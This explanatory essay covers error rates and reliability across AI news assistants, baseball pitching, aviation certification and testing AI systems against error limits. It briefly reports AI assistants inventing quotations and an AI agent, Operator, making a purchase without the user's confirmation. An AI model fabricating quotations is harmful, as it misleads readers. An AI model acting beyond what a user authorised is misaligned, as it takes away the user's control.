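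They found a significant issue in 45% of the answers and at least a minor one in 81%. The most common significant issue was sourcing, which affected 31% of answers. For example, a linked page might not support the claim. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while no other assistant exceeded 24%.

Accuracy is the category closest to what the newspaper studies measured. About one answer in five (20%) had significant inaccuracies, which could materially mislead the reader, and the rates for the four assistants ranged from 18% to 22%. Out-of-date information was a common cause. In late May 2025, three of the assistants gave some answers that named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April. One of these answers also gave the date of his death.

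Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant errors in the quotations. When asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity gave three quotations. Two appeared to be invented, and it had reworded the third.

A newsroom would treat a reporter who invented quotations as a fabricator. An AI assistant may invent them without intending to deceive, since language models can produce plausible wording that no source contains. But part of the case against fabrication still applies, because readers who learn that one quotation is false can't tell which of the others are real.

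The assistants may be improving. Among answers judged by the BBC, the share with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% between the two studies. The share with significant accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%, and that drop could be due to chance because the BBC judged only 362 answers in the first study and 237 in the second. The first study also used paid versions of some assistants, which may have made them look better, and included more questions about fast-moving stories, which may have made them look worse.

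The 45% for AI assistants and the 48% for American newspapers aren't directly comparable because they measure different things. The sources in Maier's study could count any factual error, even a wrong age. The EBU and BBC's figure leaves out minor errors but includes poor sourcing and missing context. People in the stories judged the newspapers, while journalists from broadcasters that compete with AI assistants for audiences judged the assistants. For a fair comparison, the same judges would have to mark news stories and AI answers on the same subjects without knowing which were which.

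The EBU and BBC acknowledge that all media organisations make occasional errors, but say they have "robust processes to identify, acknowledge and correct those errors". That may well be true of public broadcasters, but the American newspapers that Maier studied lacked such processes.

The 2025 results are old, because they come from models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer ones have since overtaken. The EBU was still citing those results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a different test a month later, with more encouraging results. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked chatbots about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly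 debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. This test measured resistance to known falsehoods, so it doesn't show how often chatbots get ordinary news wrong.

### AI errors in print

AI errors also reach readers through newspapers and news sites. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times distributed a supplement with a summer reading list of 15 books, ten of which did not exist. A freelance writer had used AI to compile the list for a syndication company and had not checked it, though searching for each title in a library catalogue would have taken only a few minutes. The Sun-Times said its newsroom had not created or approved the supplement.

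In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica retracted an article containing quotations that an AI tool had made up. The article attributed them to a software developer, who recognised that the words were not his.

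## Pitchers: a job where the best still miss often

Starting pitchers in Major League Baseball miss their target by about nine inches on average, even with fastballs, and about a third of the batters they face reach base. Most misses don't hurt the team, but a single one can lose a game.

### What counts as a mistake

A pitcher throws the ball from about 60 feet away, and a batter tries to hit it. The strike zone is the space above the 17-inch-wide home plate, from roughly the batter's knees to the chest. A pitch through the zone is a strike, and so is any pitch the batter swings at and misses. Three strikes put the batter out. Batters reach base if they hit the ball where nobody can field it in time, or if the pitcher throws them four "balls", which are pitches outside the zone that they don't swing at. The worst result for the pitcher is a home run, usually a hit over the outfield fence,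 which always scores at least one run.

A little under two thirds of major-league pitches count as strikes, including those that batters hit. This share measures accuracy poorly, because pitchers often aim outside the strike zone to tempt the batter into a bad swing. FanGraphs' *Why We Still Don't Have a Great Command Metric* therefore separates control, the ability to throw into the strike zone, from command, the ability to hit a particular spot. A pitcher who misses the spot has made an error, but it becomes a failure only if the batter takes advantage of it.

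### How far pitches miss

Nobody can see where a pitcher is aiming, so every measure of command relies on a guess about the target. One older camera system used the catcher's glove, and FanGraphs reports that the average pitcher missed it by 13 inches. The best pitcher in the sample missed by almost 10, even on fastballs thrown at three balls and no strikes, when a pitcher badly needs a strike. Most of the pitchers and catchers who heard these figures laughed and disagreed. They had some reason to doubt them, because catchers often move the glove before the ball arrives or use it only to signal "inside" or "outside".

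Ludwig, Brill and Wyner (2025), in *Separating Intent from Execution*, inferred the target from each pitcher's habits instead. They sorted a season's fastballs into clusters and treated the centre of each cluster as one of the pitcher's usual targets. They then estimated each pitch's intended target from where it arrived. One fastball by Max Fried arrived 8.4 inches from the most likely of three targets, which had a 90% probability under the model. Averaging the distances to all three targets, weighted by their probabilities, gave an estimated miss of 8.8 inches.

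Starting pitchers from 2021 to 2023 missed their targets by an average of 9.1 inches. The best pitcher averaged 7.05 inches over a season and the worst 10.7. The true misses may be larger, because a pitch that misses its target but arrives near another of the pitcher's usual targets looks accurate.

Pitchers look much better under a looser standard. According to Marquee Sports Network's *intended zone primer*, starting pitchers hit their intended zone, or came within two baseballs of it (about six inches), on 58% of pitches, an error rate of 42%. If misses averaged nine inches and followed a bell curve both horizontally and vertically, only about 29% of pitches would come within six inches of an exact point, an error rate of about 71%. The gap probably exists because a zone covers an area, so a pitch can miss its centre by more than six inches and still be on target.

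Small differences in the throw cause these misses. *Influence of Release Parameters on Pitch Location in Skilled Baseball Pitching* simulated small changes in the release and found that its angle affected pitch location most. A one-degree change in that angle moves the ball about a foot at the plate, so a nine-inch miss comes from an error of about three quarters of a degree.

### What a bad pitch costs

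Pitchers most want to avoid throwing a "meatball", an easy pitch to hit, typically a fastball over the middle of the plate. Sports Info Solutions' *The Meatball* found that catchers set up in the middle for only 1.1% of pitches, but 5.7% ended up there. So at least four out of five pitches that ended up in the middle were meant for somewhere else. In one case, Brady Singer's catcher asked for the low outside corner, but the ball drifted over the plate and Franmil Reyes hit it for a home run.

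Even the most hittable pitches rarely become home runs. FanGraphs' *Welcome to Meatball Watch 2025* (2025) used a model that estimates each pitch's chance of becoming a home run from its location, speed and movement and the count of balls and strikes. Batters hit home runs on 0.8% of all pitches that season and on 48 (4.8%) of the 1,000 most hittable. The most hittable pitch had a 7.5% chance of becoming a home run, and the batter hit it foul.

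Good pitches also become home runs. FanGraphs calls a pitch a meatball if the model estimates at least a 3% chance of a home run, and 3.5% of pitches met that threshold. FanGraphs' *This Week in Meatballs, Whomps per Whiff, and Other Novelty Stats* tracked 502 meatballs over one week in 2024, and 21 of them (4.2%) became home runs. At those rates, meatballs account for less than a fifth of all home runs. George Kirby threw no meatballs that week but gave up four home runs.

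The effect of accuracy over a season is less clear. Ludwig and colleagues found that each inch of better fastball accuracy was associated with about 0.3 fewer runs per nine innings, after adjusting for how hard the pitches were to hit. But FanGraphs' *Cutters and Command*, which estimated targets from the catcher's setup and camera tracking, found reliable evidence that larger misses led to worse results only for the cutter, a fastball that bends slightly. It found almost no such evidence for the standard fastball.

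The two findings may be compatible. Results for a single type of pitch mostly reflect the pitches that ended a batter's turn, so they miss much of the harm from earlier pitches that only added a ball to the count. Over a season, those extra balls lead to walks. The cutter result could also be a fluke, because testing many types of pitch gives a fair chance of finding one that stands out.

How much a bad pitch matters depends heavily on when it is thrown. Giving up a home run matters little to a team that is six runs ahead. In the deciding game of the 1960 World Series, the New York Yankees and the Pittsburgh Pirates were tied 9–9 in the last inning. Pittsburgh's Bill Mazeroski hit the second pitch he saw from the Yankees' Ralph Terry over the wall, which won the Pirates the championship.

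### Twenty-seven batters in a row

In a perfect game, a pitcher gets all 27 batters out, three in each of nine innings, without letting anyone reach base. A pitcher can miss the target many times and still do this. Perfect games are a natural test of the formula p^n, which gives the chance of n successes in a row when each has probability p. If each batter has a 32% chance of reaching base, the chance of getting 27 out in a row is 0.68^27, or about 1 in 33,000.

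| Share of batters the pitcher gets out | Chance of a perfect game |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1 in 113,000 |
| 68% | 1 in 33,000 |
| 71% | 1 in 10,400 |
| 90% | 1 in 17 |
| 97.5% | 1 in 2 |

To have a 50% chance of a perfect game, a pitcher would have to get 97.5% of batters out, which means cutting the failure rate from 32% to 2.5%.

By the end of the 2023 season, major-league pitchers had thrown 24 perfect games in about 238,000 games. Each game has two starting pitchers, so that is about one perfect game for every 20,000 starts. The formula predicts about 14, and the chance of getting 24 or more by luck alone is about 1%.

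Differences in pitchers' skill and opponents' strength can explain the gap. Suppose that the pitcher gets 71% of batters out in half of all starts, because the pitcher is good or the opposing team is weak, and 65% in the other half. The average is still 68%, but the chance of a perfect game rises to 1 in 19,000, close to the actual rate. Over 90% of the perfect games would come from the 71% starts.

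The estimate also changes a lot with a small change in the average. If 31% of batters reached base instead of 32%, the chance would be 1 in 22,000 even if every start were alike. The figures therefore don't show exactly how much of the gap comes from skill and opposition.

### An opponent who adapts

A perfect game requires a pitcher to get every batter in the opposing line-up out three times, and batters learn as the game goes on. *Hitter and Catcher Adaptation in Major League Baseball* (Steinhardt and Borowiak, 2025) attributes batters' improvement over repeated meetings with a pitcher mainly to learning by the best hitters, rather than to the pitcher tiring. The runways and historical facts that pilots and journalists deal with do not adapt to them in this way.

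A pitcher who always threw the pitch that looked best on paper would become predictable. *The complete defensive strategy* (Melville, Archibald and Grimsman, 2026) treats the contest as a zero-sum game, in which anything one side gains the other loses. Fielders can stand in better places if they know which pitch is coming, but the batter may then be able to work out the pitch from their positions. In the solution, the pitcher occasionally bluffs by throwing the "wrong" pitch for where the fielders are standing. Airline procedures, by contrast, are meant to make pilots predictable, because a crew works better when each pilot knows what the other will do.

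All airlines can become safer at the same time, but pitchers can only improve their results at the batters' expense. After pitchers dominated the 1968 season, Major League Baseball lowered the pitcher's mound and shrank the strike zone to help batters.

Pitchers' mistakes also rarely threaten anyone's life. The only major-league player to die after being hit by a pitch was Ray Chapman, in 1920. Teams can therefore judge pitchers by their average results over a season, and a pitcher who loses one game normally starts another within a week.

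### When a machine could check the umpire

Umpires make far fewer errors than pitchers, but baseball has done more to correct umpires' errors. The umpire behind the plate decides whether each pitch the batter lets go by was a ball or a strike. By a commonly quoted estimate, major-league umpires got about 6% of these calls wrong in the years before 2026.

For most of baseball's history, nobody could measure that rate precisely. Public data on where each pitch crossed the plate began in 2008, as Ludwig and colleagues note, and fans could then compare the umpire's calls with the recorded locations. The league took 18 years to act on the data. Passan (2026) reports that its Automated Ball-Strike System reached the major leagues in March 2026, after years of testing in the minor leagues.

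The umpire still makes every call first. The batter, pitcher or catcher can then challenge it, and the system decides from its own measurement of the pitch. Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026) explains that each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the umpire was right. Some of the first reversals corrected obvious mistakes, while others corrected calls that were off by millimetres.

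Players made 10,557 challenges in the 2026 regular season, or 4.35 per game, and the system overturned 5,686 calls (54%), according to Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). Catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. Catchers may do best because they watch the ball arrive from directly behind the plate. Among catchers, J.T. Realmuto of Philadelphia won 81% of his challenges, while William Contreras of Milwaukee, who made the most, won 57%. Batters did better in the playoffs than in the regular season, according to Associated Press' *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (2026).

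Players challenge only the calls they think are wrong, so the 54% doesn't measure how often umpires err overall. Three weeks into the season, CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors* reported that players had challenged 2.6% of ball and strike calls. With 54% of those overturned, umpires had been wrong on at least 1.4% of all calls. The true rate was higher, since players let many wrong calls stand.

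The same figures imply about 158 ball and strike calls per game. If umpires still get 6% wrong, they make between nine and ten errors per game, and challenges correct 2.3 of them. That would leave about seven wrong calls, an error rate of about 4.5%. These calls stand partly because close pitches are hard for players to judge, and partly because a team that loses two challenges usually can't make another.

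Baseball accepts far more errors from pitchers than from umpires because pitchers' misses are part of the contest people come to watch. An umpire's wrong call can decide a game through no fault of either team, and there is now a practical way to correct it. Even so, the league hasn't tried to remove every wrong call. It could let a machine call every pitch, but in 2026 it left the umpire in charge unless a player objected.

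## Setting a limit and showing that it is met

Baseball tolerated umpires' wrong calls for more than a century before doing much about them, but a company that wants to give a job to an AI system has to decide in advance how many errors it can accept, then find out whether the system makes fewer. Choosing the limit is mostly arithmetic, but showing that a system meets it takes evidence, and testing can't feasibly provide enough when the limit is very low.

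### What an error costs

The expected cost of failures is the number of opportunities for error multiplied by the error rate, the share of errors that nobody catches, and the harm per failure. A company that knows the most it is willing to lose can calculate its highest acceptable error rate by dividing that amount by the product of the other three quantities.

Suppose an AI system drafts 10,000 letters to customers each month, and an employee reads every letter before it goes out. Another system makes 10,000 payments a month that nobody checks. Both systems get 2% of cases wrong, and the company will accept losses of $1,000 a month from each. These figures and the others in the table are invented for illustration.

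| | Reviewed letters | Unattended payments |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per month at 2% | 200 | 200 |
| Share caught in time | 90% | 0% |
| Failures per month | 20 | 200 |
| Loss per failure | $50 | $1,000 |
| Loss per month | $1,000 | $200,000 |
| Error rate that keeps the loss to $1,000 | 2% | 0.01% |

An error rate of 2% is acceptable for the letters but ruinous for the payments, which need a rate 200 times lower. The payments need a factor of 20 because each failure does more harm, and a further factor of 10 because no reviewer checks them.

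Checking also costs money. If reading a letter costs 50 cents, the reviewer costs $5,000 a month and prevents 180 failures that would have cost $9,000 in total. The review saves more than it costs unless the system's error rate falls below about 1.1%. At the same price and catch rate, checking payments would save money unless the error rate fell below about 0.06%. It would still miss 20 failures a month, which would cost $20,000, so the payment system would also have to make fewer errors.

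In *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost*, the consultant Cook recommends weighing the harm from errors and the effort of checking before using AI for a task. Generating images is an easy case, because a bad picture usually does little harm and can be spotted at a glance. An experienced programmer may find it easy to check AI-generated code that they could have written themselves, but a non-programmer shouldn't use AI to write code for a safety-critical system.

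Cook also warns that AI errors tend to look reasonable. A model asked for the capital of Illinois might wrongly answer Chicago, but it wouldn't answer Seattle. A reviewer may therefore catch fewer than 90% of the errors. If the reviewer caught only half, the limit for the letters would fall from 2% to 0.4%.

An average loss per failure can also hide a rare disaster. If 199 of the 200 wrong payments cost nothing and the other costs $200,000, the average is still $1,000, but a small company might not survive. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because an agent that behaved safely 99% of the time and did catastrophic harm the other 1% could still have a good average. One of the incidents it cites is a purchase that OpenAI's Operator agent made without the user's confirmation.

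Their separate safety score weights a broken rule at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity, so it treats the worst violations as only four times as bad as the mildest. In the example, a wrong payment costs 20 times as much as a wrong letter. A company would do better to base the weights on its own costs and set a separate limit for failures it cannot accept even once.

### Aviation's severity classes

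Aircraft manufacturers have worked with separate limits for decades. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft design in the United States, sorts "failure conditions" into five classes in *System Design and Analysis* (2024). A failure condition is a state, caused by one or more faults or errors, that affects the aircraft or the people on board.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
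|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

Each step up in severity makes the limit a hundred times stricter. The figure for minor conditions is only a reference, and manufacturers don't have to show numerically that they meet it.

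The limit of one in a billion goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave systems a total allowance of one per 10 million hours. Adding up the probability of every possible catastrophe proved impractical, so they assumed an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the allowance, which was one per billion hours.

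The limit of one in a billion per flight hour therefore applies to each failure condition, and the limit for the whole aircraft is a hundred times higher. Boeing puts total flight hours in 2025 at 78.3 million. Over that many hours, aircraft that only just met the limit for each of 100 conditions would have about eight catastrophes from system failures alone. IATA counted eight fatal accidents from all causes that year, so real aircraft probably do much better than the limit requires.

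A single fault must not be able to cause a catastrophe, whatever the calculated probability. Meeting the numerical limit is also not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. The limit applies to equipment but not to pilots, because the FAA doesn't consider it feasible to put numbers on crew errors.

### Dividing a limit over many steps

The regulators' method of dividing one allowance into 100 shares works for any job with many steps. Suppose an AI agent has to complete a 100-step task correctly 99% of the time. Dividing the 1% allowance for failure equally gives each step 0.01%, so each step must succeed about 99.99% of the time. If each step succeeded only 99% of the time and errors were independent, the agent would complete only about 37% of its tasks correctly.

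Dividing the allowance like this is safe even if errors are not independent, because the chance that at least one step goes wrong cannot exceed the sum of the steps' error rates. If errors cluster, as they seemed to in APIFlow-Bench, the agent could meet the overall limit with a higher error rate per step.

The shares don't have to be equal. If one step is much harder than the others, it can have half of the allowance, an error rate of 0.5%, as long as the other 99 steps stay at about 0.005% each. These limits apply to the errors that remain after checking, so a step with a check that catches 90% of its errors can have ten times as many before the check.

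A limit on failures over a whole flight can require a much stricter limit on errors per input. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a flight computer allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. If the computer processes ten inputs a second, it handles 360,000 during the flight, so its error rate per input must be below about three in a quadrillion, a reliability of more than 14 nines.

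### Searching for something rare

Most of a system's warnings can be wrong even if its error rate is low, when the thing it looks for is rare. The epidemiologist Kucharski, in *Small hallucinations, big problems*, imagines using a language model to search each day's news reports for a kind of event that happens on one day in 1,000. The model has an error rate of 1%, so it misses 1% of real events and reports an event on 1% of the days without one. Over 100,000 days, the results would on average be as follows.

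| | Model flags an event | Model flags nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happened | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No event | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

The model raises 1,098 flags, and 999 of them (91%) are false. It is right on 99% of days, but a program that never flagged anything would be right on 99.9% of days while missing every event. For 90% of its flags to be correct, the model could wrongly flag only about 0.011% of ordinary days. Misses and false alarms therefore need separate limits, and the limit for false alarms depends on how rare the event is.

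Whether 91% false flags is too many depends on how much work it takes to check each one. Someone who reads only the flagged reports still skips 99% of the material. Kucharski is concerned about organisations that track a very large number of rare events. One watching for 10,000 kinds of event would get about 110 flags a day, 100 of them false, and checking them could take up much of the time the model saves.

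A second check can remove false flags. One of Kucharski's readers compares the problem with HIV testing in the 1980s, when laboratories used a different test to confirm positive results from a sensitive first test. If a second check also had a 1% error rate, and its errors were independent of those in the first check, about 98 real flags and 10 false ones would remain. Asking the same model again might remove far fewer false flags, because it could repeat its mistakes.

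### How many clean trials are enough

The obvious way to check whether a system meets a limit on its error rate is to test it many times. If the true error rate is p and trials are independent, the chance of n trials without an error is (1 − p)^n. After n trials without an error, a tester can conclude only that error rates above some level would have made that result very unlikely.

By convention, "very unlikely" means a chance below 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3 and, for small p, the denominator is about −p, so n is about 3/p. Therefore, n trials without an error show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n.

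This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. In effect, the test must be long enough that a system exactly at the limit would be expected to fail three times. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, the rule works for samples larger than 30.

| Limit on the error rate | Trials needed with no errors |
|---|---|
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 |
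| 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

For many tasks, a tester could run 300 trials in a day or two. The payment system, with its 0.01% limit, would need 30,000 correct payments in a row, or three months' worth. For a limit of one in a billion flight hours, a single aircraft would have to fly for about 340,000 years. Even all the airliners in Boeing's statistics together would need 38 years at their 2025 rate.

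A system that only just meets its limit will nearly always fail this test. With a true error rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, the chance of 300 clean trials is only 22%. At 0.1% it is 74%. A developer who wants a good chance of passing therefore needs a system with an error rate about a tenth of the limit, or a longer test that allows some errors. Supporting a 1% limit takes about 475 trials if one error is allowed and about 630 if two are. The tester has to set the number of trials in advance, because extending a test until the result looks good will pass too many bad systems.

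The rule also assumes that somebody would notice each error. When a drug trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

Sometimes it isn't plausible that a study will record no events. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes the plan for a study of 1,250 patients given a painkiller. If none of them had liver problems, the rule of three would put the true rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 such patients to have liver problems even without the drug, so they added comparison groups who had not received it.

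### When testing would take too long

The best-known use of this calculation concerns driverless cars. In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock set the limit at the US road death rate, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that they met this limit, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

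Cars about as safe as human drivers would probably kill someone over that distance, and the test would then have to be much longer. If driverless cars had a death rate 20% lower than human drivers', the same 100 cars would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of showing the difference. For a 5% difference, they would have to drive 215 billion miles.

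A participant in a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, asked why anyone would assume only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000 cars driven an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years and would reach the 275 million in just over five months. The objection to the number of years is fair, but 100,000 cars on public roads amount to a commercial service, so the public would start taking the risk before much of the evidence was available.

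Butler and Finelli had made a more general argument in 1993. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over ten hours fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Testers would wait an average of more than a million years to see a failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

Fixing errors as they appear doesn't avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli used data from a program that failed on 98% of inputs after programmers had removed one bug and on 0.08% after they had removed six. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to make the program reliable enough for the flight computer, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

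They allowed one exception. If a system handles few cases in normal use but each can be tested quickly, testers can get through many years' worth of cases in a short time. A system that receives one input a day and can be tested at ten inputs a second would need about 1.3 years of testing instead of a million. Flight computers don't qualify, because they already process about ten inputs a second in normal use.

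Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached much the same conclusion by asking how well a clean record predicts future reliability. If observers know only that a system has run for t hours without failing, they should expect an even chance that it will run for another t. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the system must therefore have already run for a billion. More generally, the chance that it survives a further s hours is t/(t + s), so after 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of a million more is about 0.1%.

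Much cheaper computing has since weakened the argument about time. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their own article, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that engineers can now simulate very long periods of operation, but point out that the results can be only as trustworthy as the simulation and the method used to check the answers.

The same is true of the AI payment system. A developer could run 30,000 simulated payments in an afternoon, but the simulations might not include the odd invoices that real suppliers send. If the marking program missed one error in ten, the developer could compensate by running about 11% more trials. But if the program always missed a kind of error that the payment system made, no number of trials would reveal it.

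### Evidence from the design

Engineers who cannot test a system for long enough can also examine how it works and how its developers built it. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible, because nobody can list every state the system might be in. Manufacturers may instead use "development assurance", a planned series of checks on the requirements, the design and the finished product. The worse the consequences of a failure, the more rigorous the checks have to be.

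In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini doubted that a development method's track record or a mathematical proof could justify claims of failure rates as low as one in a billion. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the next system will also be reliable enough is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that chance is 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the new system falls short. A mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, but the specification may not match the real world.

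Another common argument relies on redundancy. If three teams write separate versions of a program and the system follows the majority, it fails only when at least two versions fail together. If each version failed independently once in a million runs, the system would fail about three times in a trillion runs. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder than others, so different programmers tend to get the same ones wrong.

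Even so, regulators certify aircraft on this kind of evidence. According to *Design for validation*, British regulators certified the Airbus A320, which depends on computers to fly, although their head of avionics admitted that they could not fully verify its software. The FAA defends its approach on the grounds that aircraft designed under it have proved acceptably safe in service. That is good evidence that the approach works for aircraft similar to those already flying, but weaker evidence that it works for a new kind of system, which has no record of its own until it enters service.

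Design evidence can also be combined with testing. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) starts from whatever confidence in a car's safety its developers can justify before road tests, and otherwise makes the most pessimistic assumptions. In its example, this cuts the distance the cars must drive without a death from 275 million miles to 69 million. The reduction depends on no deaths occurring. In a scenario with 43 deaths, the method requires 10 to 20 times more miles than standard methods.

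Cutting the required testing to a quarter helps if the test was already nearly practical, but not if it would take a million years. How much design evidence can show probably depends on the system. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that they had never meant to set one numerical limit for all software, although some readers had assumed so.

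They also complained that the industry still kept little evidence of how well its recommended practices worked. For example, nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property of a program turned out to be false.

### Counting near misses

Minor failures and near misses are more common than disasters, so they provide evidence sooner. In Kalra and Paddock's calculation, cars must drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they match the human death rate. They need only 3.9 million miles without an injury to show the same for reported injuries, and 1.6 million without a crash for reported crashes. The 100 test cars could cover 1.6 million miles in about a month.

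To draw conclusions about deaths from crash counts, one has to know how many crashes there are for each death. For workplace accidents, Heinrich proposed a famous ratio of 300 near misses to 29 minor injuries and one major injury. *Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of guidelines for intensive care units in India, points out that this ratio was only an estimate, though some people call it a law.

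The ratio can also differ between systems. In the cockpit audits, 7% of errors at one airline had consequences, compared with 25% at another. A driverless car might have fewer minor collisions than human drivers because it never gets distracted, but still fail badly in some rare situation that a person would handle easily. Its low crash rate would then make it look safer than it was.

Near misses are most useful when they could have led to the same harm as the failures they stand in for. For the payment system, a wrong payment that the bank blocks is a good proxy, because it would have cost money if the bank had missed it. A spelling mistake in the payment reference is a much less useful one.

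### Releasing in stages

A company can also use a system on a small scale first and expand its use only if it does well. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies in which developers, insurers, governments and consumers share the liability, along with rules that regulators plan from the start to revise as they learn more. Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that some systems could face looser requirements early in their use. Society would then openly accept a risk instead of relying on technical evidence that doesn't exist.

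The rule of three can be used to decide how fast to expand. After n payments with no errors, the error rate is probably below 3/n, so the expected number of failures in the next n payments is at most about three, however large n is. A company that starts with 300 error-free test payments could therefore double the total at each stage and pass 30,000 after seven doublings, with no more than about three expected failures in any stage. This holds only while no errors occur and the payments remain similar.

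The system must also stay the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that testing supports a reliability claim only for the version of the software tested. Strictly, the count starts again after every update, even one that fixes an error, because the fix might introduce a worse one. If the supplier updated the AI model every month, a company making 10,000 payments a month would never reach 30,000 on the same version.

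Releasing in stages is a poor way to test for failures that must not happen even once, since the first sign of trouble could be the disaster. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 article describes another option, which is to design the system so that it depends less on the software. Under British nuclear guidelines at the time, engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further protection a plant needed had to come from separate safety systems.

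The company with the payment system could do something similar by letting the system make only small payments and sending larger ones to an employee. If that capped the loss from any failure at $50, the acceptable error rate for 10,000 payments a month would rise from 0.01% to 0.2%. The company could then show that the system met its limit with 1,500 correct payments in a row instead of 30,000.

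## What repeated tests show about current AI systems

Most published tests of AI systems are much smaller than the payment trials in that example, and many give a model only one attempt at each task. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a single right answer may be luck. Tests that repeat every task show that the best models can do nearly all easy tasks but don't get all of them right every time.

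### Three ways to score repeated attempts

Pass@1 is the average share of tasks a model gets right in a single attempt, which many benchmarks call accuracy. Pass@k is the share it gets right at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share it gets right in all k attempts.

*AI's Reliability Gap*, an essay arguing that unreliability limits AI's economic effects, gives the example of a model with an 80% chance of success on each attempt. The chance that it succeeds at least once in four attempts is 1 − 0.2^4, or 99.8%, while the chance that it succeeds all four times is 0.8^4, or 41%.

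The choice between pass@k and pass^k depends on whether anyone can tell a right answer from a wrong one. A programmer with good automatic tests can ask a model for four versions of a program and keep one that passes, so pass@4 is a fair guide. An unattended payment system sends money on every attempt, so its owner needs a high pass^k for a large k.

The example also assumes that every task is equally hard for the model. The table compares such a model with one that always succeeds on 80 of 100 tasks and always fails on the other 20.

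| | Model A: 80% chance on every task | Model B: always right on 80% of tasks, always wrong on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 80% | 80% |
| Pass@4 | 99.8% | 80% |
| Pass^4 | 41% | 80% |

Retrying helps Model A if someone can recognise a success, but it never helps Model B. However, Model B's owner can find out which tasks it can't do and give those to a person.

Most real models are in between. If attempts at the same task are independent, the true pass^k is at least pass@1 raised to the power k. The further it is above that minimum, the more the errors cluster on particular tasks.

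### Easy questions, sixteen answers

On November 24, 2026, Google DeepMind released a test that scores models in this way on questions most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) describes 544 prompts covering 20 basic skills, such as counting objects, simple arithmetic and following formatting rules. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

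The prompts form 136 families, each with an original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. A model gets credit for a family only if all 16 answers are right, four for each prompt, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. The models could not search the web or run code.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five got 96% to 98% of prompts right in a single attempt, and each solved every prompt family at least once. But they got only 80.5% to 92.4% of families right every time, averaging 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

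Astra's errors clustered heavily. It answered 97.8% of prompts correctly in a single attempt. If errors were independent and equally likely on every prompt, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 70% of the time. But it failed only about ten of the 136 families. If nearly all of its wrong answers were in those families, it got about 29% of the answers in them wrong.

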